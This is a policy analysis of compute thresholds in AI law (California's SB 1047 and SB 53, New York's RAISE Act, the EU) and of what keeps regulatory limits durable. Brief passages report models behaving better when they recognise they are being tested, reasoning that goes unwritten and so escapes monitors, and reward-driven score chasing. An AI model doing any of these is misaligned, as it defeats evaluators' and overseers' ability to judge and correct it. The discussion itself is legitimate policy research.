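The committee also changed the rule for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. The earlier text made a company responsible for the resulting model if it used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. The June amendments replaced this with a fixed 3 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, the two thresholds were almost the same. For one trained with 10^27 FLOP, the fixed threshold made the new company responsible after about a tenth as much fine-tuning as the earlier rule. The EU later replaced a fixed number with a share of the original compute.

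The 3 × 10^25 figure was not based on evidence. The committee's staff noted that, according to OpenAI, a model's behavior starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to a leaked specification, which is 65 million times as many. The staff saw "a clear disconnect" and left it to the new state body to correct.

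In August, Wiener added a second dollar test. A company that spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties, and no agency could change that figure. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, said this would protect open-source developers. He credited talks with industry, academics and the open-source community for the August amendments as a whole, but didn't say who had asked for which change. At $1 per 10^18 FLOP, fine-tuning at the bill's compute threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $30 million, so the new test would have exempted nobody at first. It would mainly have protected fine-tuners if an agency later lowered the compute threshold.

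Most of the public argument was about liability and state oversight rather than the 10^26 threshold. After the August amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a letter quoted by techyes that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". By most accounts, OpenAI and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator still opposed it.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, and asked for rules based on evidence. His argument about small models would support a lower threshold, or a separate one for specialized models, as in Biden's order.

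### SB 53: a revenue test against expert advice

Newsom appointed a group of experts led by scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment. In June 2025, the group reported that training compute might work best as an inexpensive first filter. It also cautioned against generic thresholds based on a company's size, because small companies, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models.

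Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly required companies to publish their safety practices. On July 8, 2025, its text covered any developer that had used more than 10^26 FLOP. Eight days later Wiener agreed to limit the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The July staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), gives two sources for this change. It quotes the experts' doubts about compute and notes that Anthropic had recently mentioned $100 million in its proposal for transparency rules.

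The experts' doubts are a weak justification for the change, since the same report warned against tests of company size. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, but the company's revenue was already far above that, so the test did not exempt it. The committee's other reason, sparing startups, explains the change better.

The July amendments also tightened the bill in two ways. They counted compute from later fine-tuning and other modifications toward the 10^26 total, so a developer that used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for the main run and 3 × 10^25 afterwards would be covered. They also lowered the threshold for a catastrophic risk from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. Both changes became law. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* confirms that the enacted law counts cumulative compute.

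On September 5, Wiener raised the revenue test to $500 million. Developers above 10^26 operations but below that revenue still had lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about each model and reporting serious incidents. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the narrowing as a response to opponents. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed independent audits planned for 2030, and took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a large developer.

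In the letter in that analysis, three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size" and did not ask for a higher revenue test. They also quoted the experts on DeepSeek. Any plausible revenue test would cover their largest members, so the groups had nothing to gain from one that exempted smaller rivals. Anthropic's letter supported sparing smaller companies, but the quoted text gives no figure. The University of California also backed the bill, which planned a public computing cluster that the university might host.

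The best clue about who wanted the $500 million figure is Wiener's statement at the hearing that he had worked on the amendments with stakeholders "including the administration", as CalMatters reported. Newsom's office had the leverage to ask for the change because he could veto the bill, as he had the previous one, but Wiener did not say that it asked for this number. Lobbying filings rarely settle such questions, because California's forms list the bills a company lobbied on but not the wording it wanted.

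Wiener said the bill kept 10^26 because it was "consistent with what we did with SB 1047", which had matched Biden's order. The threshold lasted partly because lawmakers could cite an earlier text each time.

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law had the same compute threshold he had criticized, plus a company size test his experts had advised against. He could defend the decision because a law that mostly requires disclosure does less harm if it covers the wrong companies. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the law aims to cover the largest developers while avoiding burdens on smaller ones. SB 1047's supporters had said much the same of their bill, which suggests that the duties and penalties mattered more to Newsom than the threshold.

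### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It combined a 10^26 FLOP threshold with a cost test, as SB 1047 had, and exempted universities doing research. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it, and they replaced the cost test with California's revenue test.

All the versions compared in the table use 10^26 FLOP. An asterisk marks a widely reported figure from outside the documents named in this section.

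| Version | Size test for the main duties | Maximum fine | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Model cost over $100 million | 10% of compute cost, then 30% | 72 hours |
| SB 53, July 8, 2025 | None | Left blank | 15 days |
| SB 53, after July 16 | Revenue over $100 million | $10 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| SB 53, enacted | Revenue over $500 million | $1 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
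| RAISE, June 2025 | Model cost over $100 million* | $10 million, then $30 million | 72 hours |
| RAISE, amended | Revenue over $500 million | $1 million, then $3 million* | 72 hours |

The original RAISE fines were $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts SB 1047's 10 and 30 percent would give for a model that cost $100 million, though the match may be a coincidence. The amendments cut the fines to a tenth of those amounts. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The amendments kept the 72-hour deadline, so New York's law remains stricter than California's in that respect.

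By most accounts, Hochul wanted New York's law to follow California's closely, and technology companies had lobbied her to weaken it. A political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had also begun campaigning against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. Hochul's role in negotiating the amendments is well documented, but whether the fund influenced her is a guess. Matching California's numbers also makes compliance easier for companies, which would explain the change to $500 million without any pressure, but not why she kept the 72-hour reporting deadline.

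Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California had dropped a similar requirement ten months earlier. The audit requirement makes the Illinois law much more demanding without changing the compute threshold.

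### How many developers the tests removed

The size tests exclude different companies. The four developers below are invented.

| Developer | Largest run (FLOP) | Cost | Yearly revenue | Biden's order | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 3 × 10^26 | $300 million | $5 billion | Covered | Covered | Full duties |
| Startup with rich investors | 1.5 × 10^26 | $150 million | $20 million | Covered | Covered | Light duties |
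| Company with cheap chips | 1.2 × 10^26 | $60 million | $700 million | Covered | Exempt | Full duties |
| Smaller lab | 5 × 10^25 | $50 million | $800 million | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A revenue test suits a law meant to spare companies that can't afford compliance, but it can also exempt well-funded startups. A startup can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a model as large as any rival's while having almost no revenue. The experts had also worried that size tests would catch big companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids that problem because a company must also meet the compute threshold to be covered.

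The revenue test excluded few developers, if any, when SB 53 passed. *SB 53 FAQs* reported that only two developers were known to have exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that five to eight companies fall under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also states that no current model meets the compute threshold. That contradicts the FAQ and is probably wrong, since public estimates put xAI's Grok 3 above 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. The estimate of five to eight makes more sense as a forecast of which companies would soon cross the compute threshold.

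The list was therefore short mainly because of the compute threshold. The revenue test matters more as more startups pass 10^26. If ten developers had passed that threshold and three of them earned less than $500 million, only seven would have full duties. The other three would still have to report serious incidents in California.

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definitions, including the 10^26 and $500 million figures. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027. Only the legislature can make the changes, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the compute figures itself.

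### Federal attempts to set or override a number

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing program. Its compute threshold is also 10^26 FLOP. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

In December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the state thresholds remain unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. SB 53 allows California officials to accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict.

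Trump's own June 2026 order on advanced models relies on cooperation. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes it as an effort to strengthen security while speeding up AI development. Under the Federal Register text, developers can give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out any mandatory license for developing or releasing a model, so a company that passes its threshold does not have to wait for approval.

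## Do compute thresholds lose their meaning when nobody amends them?

Nobody has amended the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold or the 10^26 in the American state laws, but both already work differently from how lawmakers expected, a case of policy drift. Developers keep using more compute for their largest models, so more models pass a fixed threshold each year. They also need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability, so some very capable models stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold can therefore come to cover many ordinary models and still miss some of the best ones.

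### How soon the largest models reach a threshold

Training compute for the leading language models grows about fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. If the largest model so far used C FLOP, the threshold is L, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, then:

years until a model crosses = log(L ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

For a threshold ten times above today's largest model, this gives log(10) ÷ log(5), or 1.43 years (about 17 months). Epoch AI gives a range of four to six for the growth rate, so the time could be 15 to 20 months. At fivefold annual growth, even a threshold a hundred times above the largest model would last less than three years.

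Models don't cross thresholds as regularly as the trend implies. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was trained with about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP, so if training compute grew fivefold a year, another model would have crossed 10^26 around March 2024. By Epoch AI's estimate, the first model known to have done so was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

Growth may also be slowing. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released a year earlier, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The trend would have produced a run of about 2.5 × 10^27 by then. Companies disclose little, so larger runs may exist, but developers seem to have changed course. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that each GPT generation used to be roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining (the main stage, in which a model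 learns to predict text) to continue the pattern, but OpenAI used less. Training runs have also grown 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, after which longer runs would stop making economic sense. If run length stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold increase would take 22 months instead of 17.

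### How many models are above the thresholds

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimated that 23 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. The table applies the paper's median growth rates to that figure.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 |
| 2025 | 45 |
| 2026 | 77 |
| 2027 | 117 |
| 2028 | 165 |

The 90 percent range for the end of 2028 is wide, from 103 to 306 models. The paper's median forecast for models above 10^26 by then is 81. Epoch AI, which counts only notable models, projected about 30 above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The threshold EU negotiators chose covered a few known models, and it may cover more than a hundred without any further vote.

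By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, which roughly fits the forecast. Counts for late 2026 are much less reliable. To find large models from lesser-known companies, Epoch AI looked for benchmark scores at least as good as those of the weakest models known to have exceeded 10^25 FLOP, such as the original GPT-4. That was a reasonable way to find candidates when matching GPT-4 took about as much compute as GPT-4 used, but much smaller models can now match it.

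### Capable models below the threshold

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same ability with less compute, a gain Epoch AI calls software efficiency. If the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, roughly the rate researchers estimated for language models between 2012 and 2023, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about two years.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can weaken a compute threshold faster. A developer might use 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model and then 8 × 10^24 to distill it into a small one. Since the EU does not count the large model's compute toward the small one's total, the small model stays below the EU's 10^25 threshold even if it has much of the large model's ability.

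Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good results, has added a great deal of ability after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. That gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. Developers in the EU and California must count reinforcement learning toward the threshold, but not the computation a model uses when it answers, so a model that improves by thinking for longer gets no closer to the threshold.

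The strongest evidence came in December 2026, when Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, some of them far less. These included models that had advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). McCandlish clarified that the figures include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research.

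"Most" allows for exceptions, and one commenter on that post thought the largest Claude models had probably used more. A single model above 10^26 brings its developer under California's law, so Anthropic may well be covered anyway. But a rival that followed the same path and never crossed the threshold would have no obligations under that law, however capable its models were. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. That would bind its competitors too, but companies rarely ask for thresholds that would subject more of their own models to regulation.

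### Is compute still a useful first filter?

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for compute thresholds in 2024. They argued that compute correlates with capability, that developers can calculate compute before training begins, and that outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to use compute only to decide which models to examine more closely. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also recommends compute as an initial measure, but adds that better data and model designs can raise capability without more compute.

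That paper also shows how quickly the numbers become outdated. In March 2025 it described 10^26 as above the frontier, a month after Grok 3 had apparently crossed that threshold.

Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, made the main case against compute thresholds in a 2024 paper. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. The 2026 disclosures support her first point, but they also weaken the claim that compute is hard to hide. A large training run needs thousands of chips, so an official with access to a company's records could find it. Everyone else has had to guess how much compute was used, and McCandlish said that people tended to guess too high.

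Compute thresholds also matter for proposed international agreements, many of which depend on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN points out that if a frontier model needs less than 10^26 FLOP, inspectors would have to watch many smaller clusters to find everyone who could train one.

When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than covering a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model that is covered does some unnecessary paperwork and, in the EU, can ask for an exemption. If the threshold misses a dangerous model, that model may get no outside review. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25, but California has no such power, so better algorithms weaken California's threshold more than the EU's.

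### Thresholds based on something else

One alternative is to define the threshold relative to the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* considered a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, and its median forecast was that the rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028. Hooker also preferred thresholds that move. A relative threshold avoids covering more and more ordinary models, but it assumes that a model's risk depends on how close it is to the frontier. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the rule would cover a model trained with 10^26. A year later, on the fivefold trend, the cutoff would be 2.5 × 10^26, and a new model trained with 10^26 would be exempt even though it could do as much harm as the earlier one. A relative threshold would also not cover small, efficient models.

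Capability tests measure what lawmakers care about more directly than compute thresholds do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, describes a biological weapons test in which novices attempt part of the process in a simulation, and testers compare the success rates of those with and without the model's help. Several developers have specified in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risks without adequate safeguards. But capability tests come late for a legal trigger, because a developer can't run them until it has a model. They are also slow and expensive, and their results depend on the model behaving normally during the test. Of four recent Claude models that Anthropic compared, the strongest, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of when it was being tested.

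A company's revenue is easier to audit than compute or capability, and better algorithms don't make it a worse measure of size. If California used revenue alone, it could cover a rich developer whose efficient models fall below the compute threshold. But California applies the revenue test in addition to the compute threshold, so the test can only reduce the number of developers covered.

### A limit on perplexity

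In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by a different measure, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining a model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training loss is the average of −log(probability) for the tokens that came next, and perplexity is e raised to that loss. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, so the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

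According to text quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects major new abilities when a model's loss reaches 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's best released model was at 0.761, and an unreleased one was at 0.732. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits they won't cross until they reach some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on November 30 and want safeguards in place before each step up. Such limits would cap development rather than trigger duties.

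One large advantage of perplexity over compute is that it falls whether a developer uses more chips or better algorithms, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by becoming more efficient. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member at the evaluator METR who considered perplexity a better guide than compute alone for that reason. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts.

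Anthropic replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reproduces figures for OpenAI's older models that illustrate the problem. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
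|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable.

Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. Companies try to score well on ordinary benchmarks, but under a perplexity limit they would want a bad score, and they would lose almost nothing by getting one because customers don't buy prediction accuracy. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or leave the test text in an unfamiliar format, without hurting the finished product. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same point with the example of a model that never uses the letter Z, which could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary English badly. They still support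 a perplexity limit as one part of a larger scheme.

Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Measuring every model's loss per character on the same text would remove that distortion, but companies would still have an incentive to score badly.

Kaplan's last objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, Anthropic found that its larger recent models misbehaved less in automated tests, with misbehavior scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. But the comparison covers only four models from one company, and the largest was the best at recognizing tests, so it may have behaved better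 because it knew it was being tested. Pachocki has the opposite worry, that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down for monitors to read. Kaplan concedes that this happens but expects better pretraining to improve the monitors as well.

Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and track it alongside capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A fixed perplexity limit would probably need those other measures, because its meaning could drift too. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had been falling four to ten times faster since early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in its capability scores, so the same loss may correspond to a different level of ability in a year.

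## Which ways of writing a threshold have made it last?

People who want a safety threshold to last usually want it to stay the same when companies or a new government press for a looser one, but to change when researchers learn more about the danger. These goals conflict because most ways of preventing the first kind of change also prevent the second.

No government has loosened the American cap on sulfur dioxide, a gas that coal plants emit, but the cap has also been hard to tighten. In 1990 Congress passed a law limiting power plants nationwide to 8.95 million tons a year from 2010. In 2005 EPA tried to push emissions in the eastern states much lower, partly by making plants hand in more than one of the permits created by the 1990 law for each ton they emitted. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that EPA could not change how many tons each permit covered. Other rules and a shift from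 coal to gas have since brought emissions below a million tons a year, so the cap no longer constrains power plants.

Nielson (2018), in *Sticky Regulations*, argues that slow procedure can help an agency by making its rules more stable, because companies invest in meeting a rule only if they expect it to survive until the investment pays off. Money already spent can also protect a rule. *Executive Action That Lasts*, a study of presidents' decisions, found that a later president's disagreement was not enough to explain which decisions survived. It argues that decisions are harder to reverse when they release, move or alter government assets. Limits are probably also harder to reverse once people have spent money to meet them. Chrysler opposed the 1986 cut in fuel economy standards because it had already paid to comply, and a town that has built a filter plant gains little from repeal. A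 threshold that triggers only paperwork creates no comparable investment to protect it.

### Numbers in statutes and numbers left to agencies

If legislators write a figure into a law, only another law can change it, but they do pass such laws. In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and hydrocarbon emissions from new cars by about 90 percent by model year 1975. EPA granted a delay, and Congress voted for longer ones in 1974 and 1977. Congress kept the percentage, but the full cuts arrived only around 1980.

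Legislators can instead state a test and let an agency choose the number. The number lasts longer when the test gives the agency less discretion. The test for air standards, which bars the agency from considering cost, gives much less discretion than the four factors NHTSA weighs in setting fuel economy targets. The second Trump administration wanted to loosen both the soot limit and the fuel economy targets, but so far it has loosened only the targets. Nielson doubts that procedure can do much to stabilize the most disputed rules. Nielson's *Sticky Regulations and Net Neutrality*, written after several reversals of the federal rules on how internet providers treat traffic, concludes that rulemaking is a poor substitute for legislation when stability matters.

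### What judges decide since 2024

For forty years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, judges accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if it was reasonable, and the agency could later switch to another reasonable reading. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright* in June 2024. *New Challenges for Federal Regulations* (Revesz, 2025) notes that some people saw the ruling, along with a 2022 decision against EPA, as a heavy blow to regulation.

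Under the ruling, judges now decide for themselves what a phrase such as "maximum feasible" means, but whether 9 or 10 micrograms of soot meets a legal test is still mainly the agency's choice, if it explains the choice properly. The Court also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion, in which case judges enforce only the limits of that discretion. The ruling covers federal agencies, so it does not govern how state courts in California or New York review state agencies.

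*Loper Bright* should make it harder for agencies to switch back and forth between interpretations of a statute. If a court decides whether NHTSA may count electric cars in its baseline, no later administration can reverse the answer with an interpretive rule. Until a court has ruled, though, a new administration can claim that its predecessor misread the law and that it must therefore undo the threshold. EPA listed *Loper Bright* among its reasons for reconsidering some of its PFAS limits.

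The Court justified ending deference partly by describing agencies that changed their readings of the law whenever they liked. Bressman and Stack (2025) tested that description in *Regulatory Settlement, Stare Decisis, and Loper Bright*. According to Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash*, they found 96 decisions between 2004 and 2024 in which the D.C. Circuit had upheld a regulation because the law was unclear and the agency's reading was reasonable. They found few cases in which the agency later reversed that reading. This is good evidence against the Court's description, but it does not show that numbers were stable. The swings in fuel economy targets came mostly from weighing the same factors differently, so a count of reversed readings would miss them, and ending deference won't prevent them.

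### Reviews, schedules and committees

A legal duty to review a number works when somebody can enforce it. President Obama stopped one revision of the ozone limit, but EPA still had a five-year deadline for reviewing air standards, and a lawsuit over missing that deadline led to the 2015 limit. General requirements to review old rules have done much less. Every president from Carter to Obama ordered such reviews, and a 1980 law requires ten-year reviews of rules that affect many small businesses. Mercatus Center's *HHS's Innovative New Sunset Regulation* reports that most observers think these reviews never became established in the agencies.

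Agencies often revise their rules without a formal review. Wagner, West and colleagues, in *Dynamic Rulemaking*, traced 183 rules from EPA, OSHA and the Federal Communications Commission and found that the agencies had revised 73 percent of them at least once, with 462 revisions in all. Fewer than 1 percent of the revisions came from a formal review. Agencies usually gave reasons of their own, and the next most common triggers were letters and petitions from interest groups. Wagner and colleagues took these reasons from the agencies' own explanations, which they think understate political pressure. Only a third of the revisions went through notice and comment. EPA revised one rule on testing a group of industrial chemicals five times in six years without notice and comment, and changes that each looked minor added up to a significant one.

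The consequence of a missed review matters more than how often the law requires one. In 1984 Congress banned companies from putting untreated hazardous waste in landfills after a series of dates, unless EPA had set treatment standards by then. Companies needed the standards to stay in business, and EPA, which had missed many earlier deadlines, largely met these. In 2021 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule with the opposite default, under which most of its regulations would expire if nobody reviewed them. A busy or hostile department could have abolished a limit by doing nothing, but a new administration withdrew the rule before it took effect.

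Automatic tightening has a mixed record too. As soon as the EU's 2025 limit on car emissions threatened to cost carmakers money, the EU let them meet it as a three-year average. The most successful example is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its original schedule would have halved the use of the main ones by the end of the 1990s. Countries must commission scientific assessments at least every four years, and they can vote to speed up the schedule without each ratifying the treaty again. They did so, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. The chemicals had few producers and substitutes arrived quickly, whereas carmakers had neither advantage.

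An expert committee has less power than its reputation suggests, because an agency head who can replace its members can eventually get different advice. EPA must explain any important departure from CASAC's advice, and this duty probably helped to protect the soot limit in 2025, when EPA went to court instead of consulting its advisers again. The duty gave less protection in the 2020 review. EPA had dissolved the panel of specialists that helped the committee with soot research in 2018, and the committee itself split over the limit. The next administrator replaced the whole committee.

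### A ban on weakening

The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to review each limit at least every six years, and any revision must "maintain, or provide for greater, protection of the health of persons". Lawyers call the second requirement an anti-backsliding clause. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit read it to mean that revisions "may increase but not decrease health protections". Because the clause covers health protection rather than the number itself, EPA could perhaps raise a limit if new research showed that the higher number was just as safe. The Act comes closer than anything else in this group to both keeping limits current and preventing weaker protection.

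The clause seems to have protected the limits for PFOA and PFOS, the two best-known PFAS, since EPA proposed to extend the deadline for meeting those limits instead of raising them. EPA is trying to avoid the clause for four other PFAS. The 2024 rule limited three of them to 10 parts per trillion each and set a combined index for mixtures that could include the fourth. EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) would abolish all of these limits, and EPA states that it has not reassessed the science.

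EPA's argument is procedural. The law lets EPA propose a limit "concurrent with the determination to regulate" a chemical. In 2023 EPA proposed these limits together with its preliminary decision to regulate. It now thinks "determination" means the final decision, so the public should have had two rounds of comment instead of one.

EPA gives two reasons why the ban on weakening does not stop it:

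- The clause covers revisions of lawful limits, and EPA issued these unlawfully. When a court strikes down a limit, the clause does not apply, so it should not apply here.
- Even if the clause applies, the proper comparison is with the protection people have now. Water systems do not have to comply until 2029, so abolishing the limits takes nothing away.

Either reason would leave a large gap in the clause. Under the first, a new administration could search its predecessor's rule for a procedural mistake and then repeal the limit without any evidence about health. The comparison with courts is weak, because a court hears both sides before it strikes down a rule, whereas here EPA itself would decide whether there had been a mistake. Under the second, the clause would not protect a limit until its deadline had passed. The PFAS rule set its deadline five years away, which is longer than a presidential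 term, and postponing a deadline would leave the limit unprotected for even longer.

Earthjustice, NRDC and the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) argue that the clause flatly forbids the repeal. If EPA did skip a step, they say, it could correct the mistake and propose the limits again. They also rely on a 2023 D.C. Circuit ruling that EPA could not withdraw a decision to regulate perchlorate, a rocket fuel ingredient. EPA answers that it had tried to withdraw that decision because of new science, not a legal error. In *EPA's Proposal to Remove Drinking Water Standards for Four PFAS*, Vargas (2026) writes that EPA may have to consider a narrower remedy, canceling the limits but keeping the decisions to regulate. The law would then require EPA to propose new limits within 24 months of those decisions.

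The repeal matters more for the precedent it would set than for the money at stake, which is small. EPA expects it to save $11.6 million a year and to cost $6.7 million in lost health benefits, though it could put figures on only one of the chemicals. Most systems with that chemical must treat their water for PFOA or PFOS anyway. In January 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused EPA's request to strike down the limits, because the arguments were "not so clear as to warrant summary action". Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* records that the court also refused to pause the case in March and heard argument on September 18.

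A ban on weakening limits gives an agency a reason to set looser ones at the start, or none. EPA did not regulate a new chemical through the process Congress created in 1996 until its 2024 PFAS rule, though the other steps in that process probably explain more of the delay than the ban does.

### Published derivations and separate penalties

When an agency publishes the calculation behind a number, other people can redo it, but someone needs to have a duty to do so. The European Commission's estimate of instrument errors did not stop national governments from allowing a bigger margin in the diesel road test, but it showed that the margin was too large, and the EU later cut it. EPA's arsenic limit stayed the same even after new cancer estimates had changed the result of the agency's own method.

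Penalties usually sit in a separate provision, which makes them easy to raise or cut without changing the threshold. Congress cut the fuel economy penalty to zero and left the standards alone. OSHA's maximum fine for a serious violation had been $7,000 since 1990, until a 2015 law required agencies to adjust their fines for inflation every year. OSHA raised it to $12,471 in 2016 without reopening any exposure limit. Even a large fine depends on enforcement, since, as McLaughlin (2026) points out, agencies can also ease the pressure by changing inspections, permits and settlements.

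### Four clauses for an AI law

The table adapts four of these tools to AI. The figures are illustrations.

| Tool | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Compute filter, then a capability test | Developers must notify the regulator of any model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Full duties apply unless outside testers find that the model has none of the dangerous abilities the law lists. |
| Review date with named evidence | Every March the regulator publishes the largest known training run, the number of developers above the filter, serious incidents, and the least compute with which any model has reached a listed ability. If it misses the date, the filter falls to a third of its value. |
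| Duty to explain | Within 30 days of changing the filter, the regulator publishes the data, the calculation and the names of everyone who asked for the change. |
| Expert amendment within bounds | A panel may set the filter anywhere from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. It can lower the filter at once but must take comments for 60 days before raising it. |

The objection that AI changes too fast for procedure applies most to the capability test, because any test may be out of date within months. The law should therefore list abilities, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and let the regulator replace the tests. Placing the burden of proof on the developer also helps, because the duties then stay in place if a test is slow or inconclusive. The filter would still miss small, efficient models, so the regulator needs a power like the European Commission's to designate models that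 fall below it.

How often a compute filter needs review depends partly on how much margin it starts with. Suppose the least compute any model has used to reach a listed ability is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year. A year later the same ability would take 10^25 FLOP, so a filter set at that level today should last until the next annual review. With a review every two years, the filter would have to start at about 3 × 10^24. A wider margin allows slower reviews but covers more harmless models. Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, could use up the margin sooner unless the regulator also counts the larger model's compute.

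The duty to explain hardly slows a regulator, which can act first and publish its reasons later. It is also the weakest protection against capture, where the regulated come to control the regulator, because it exposes a bad reason without blocking the change. It also would not bind legislators, who raised California's revenue test to $500 million without a public record of who had proposed that figure.

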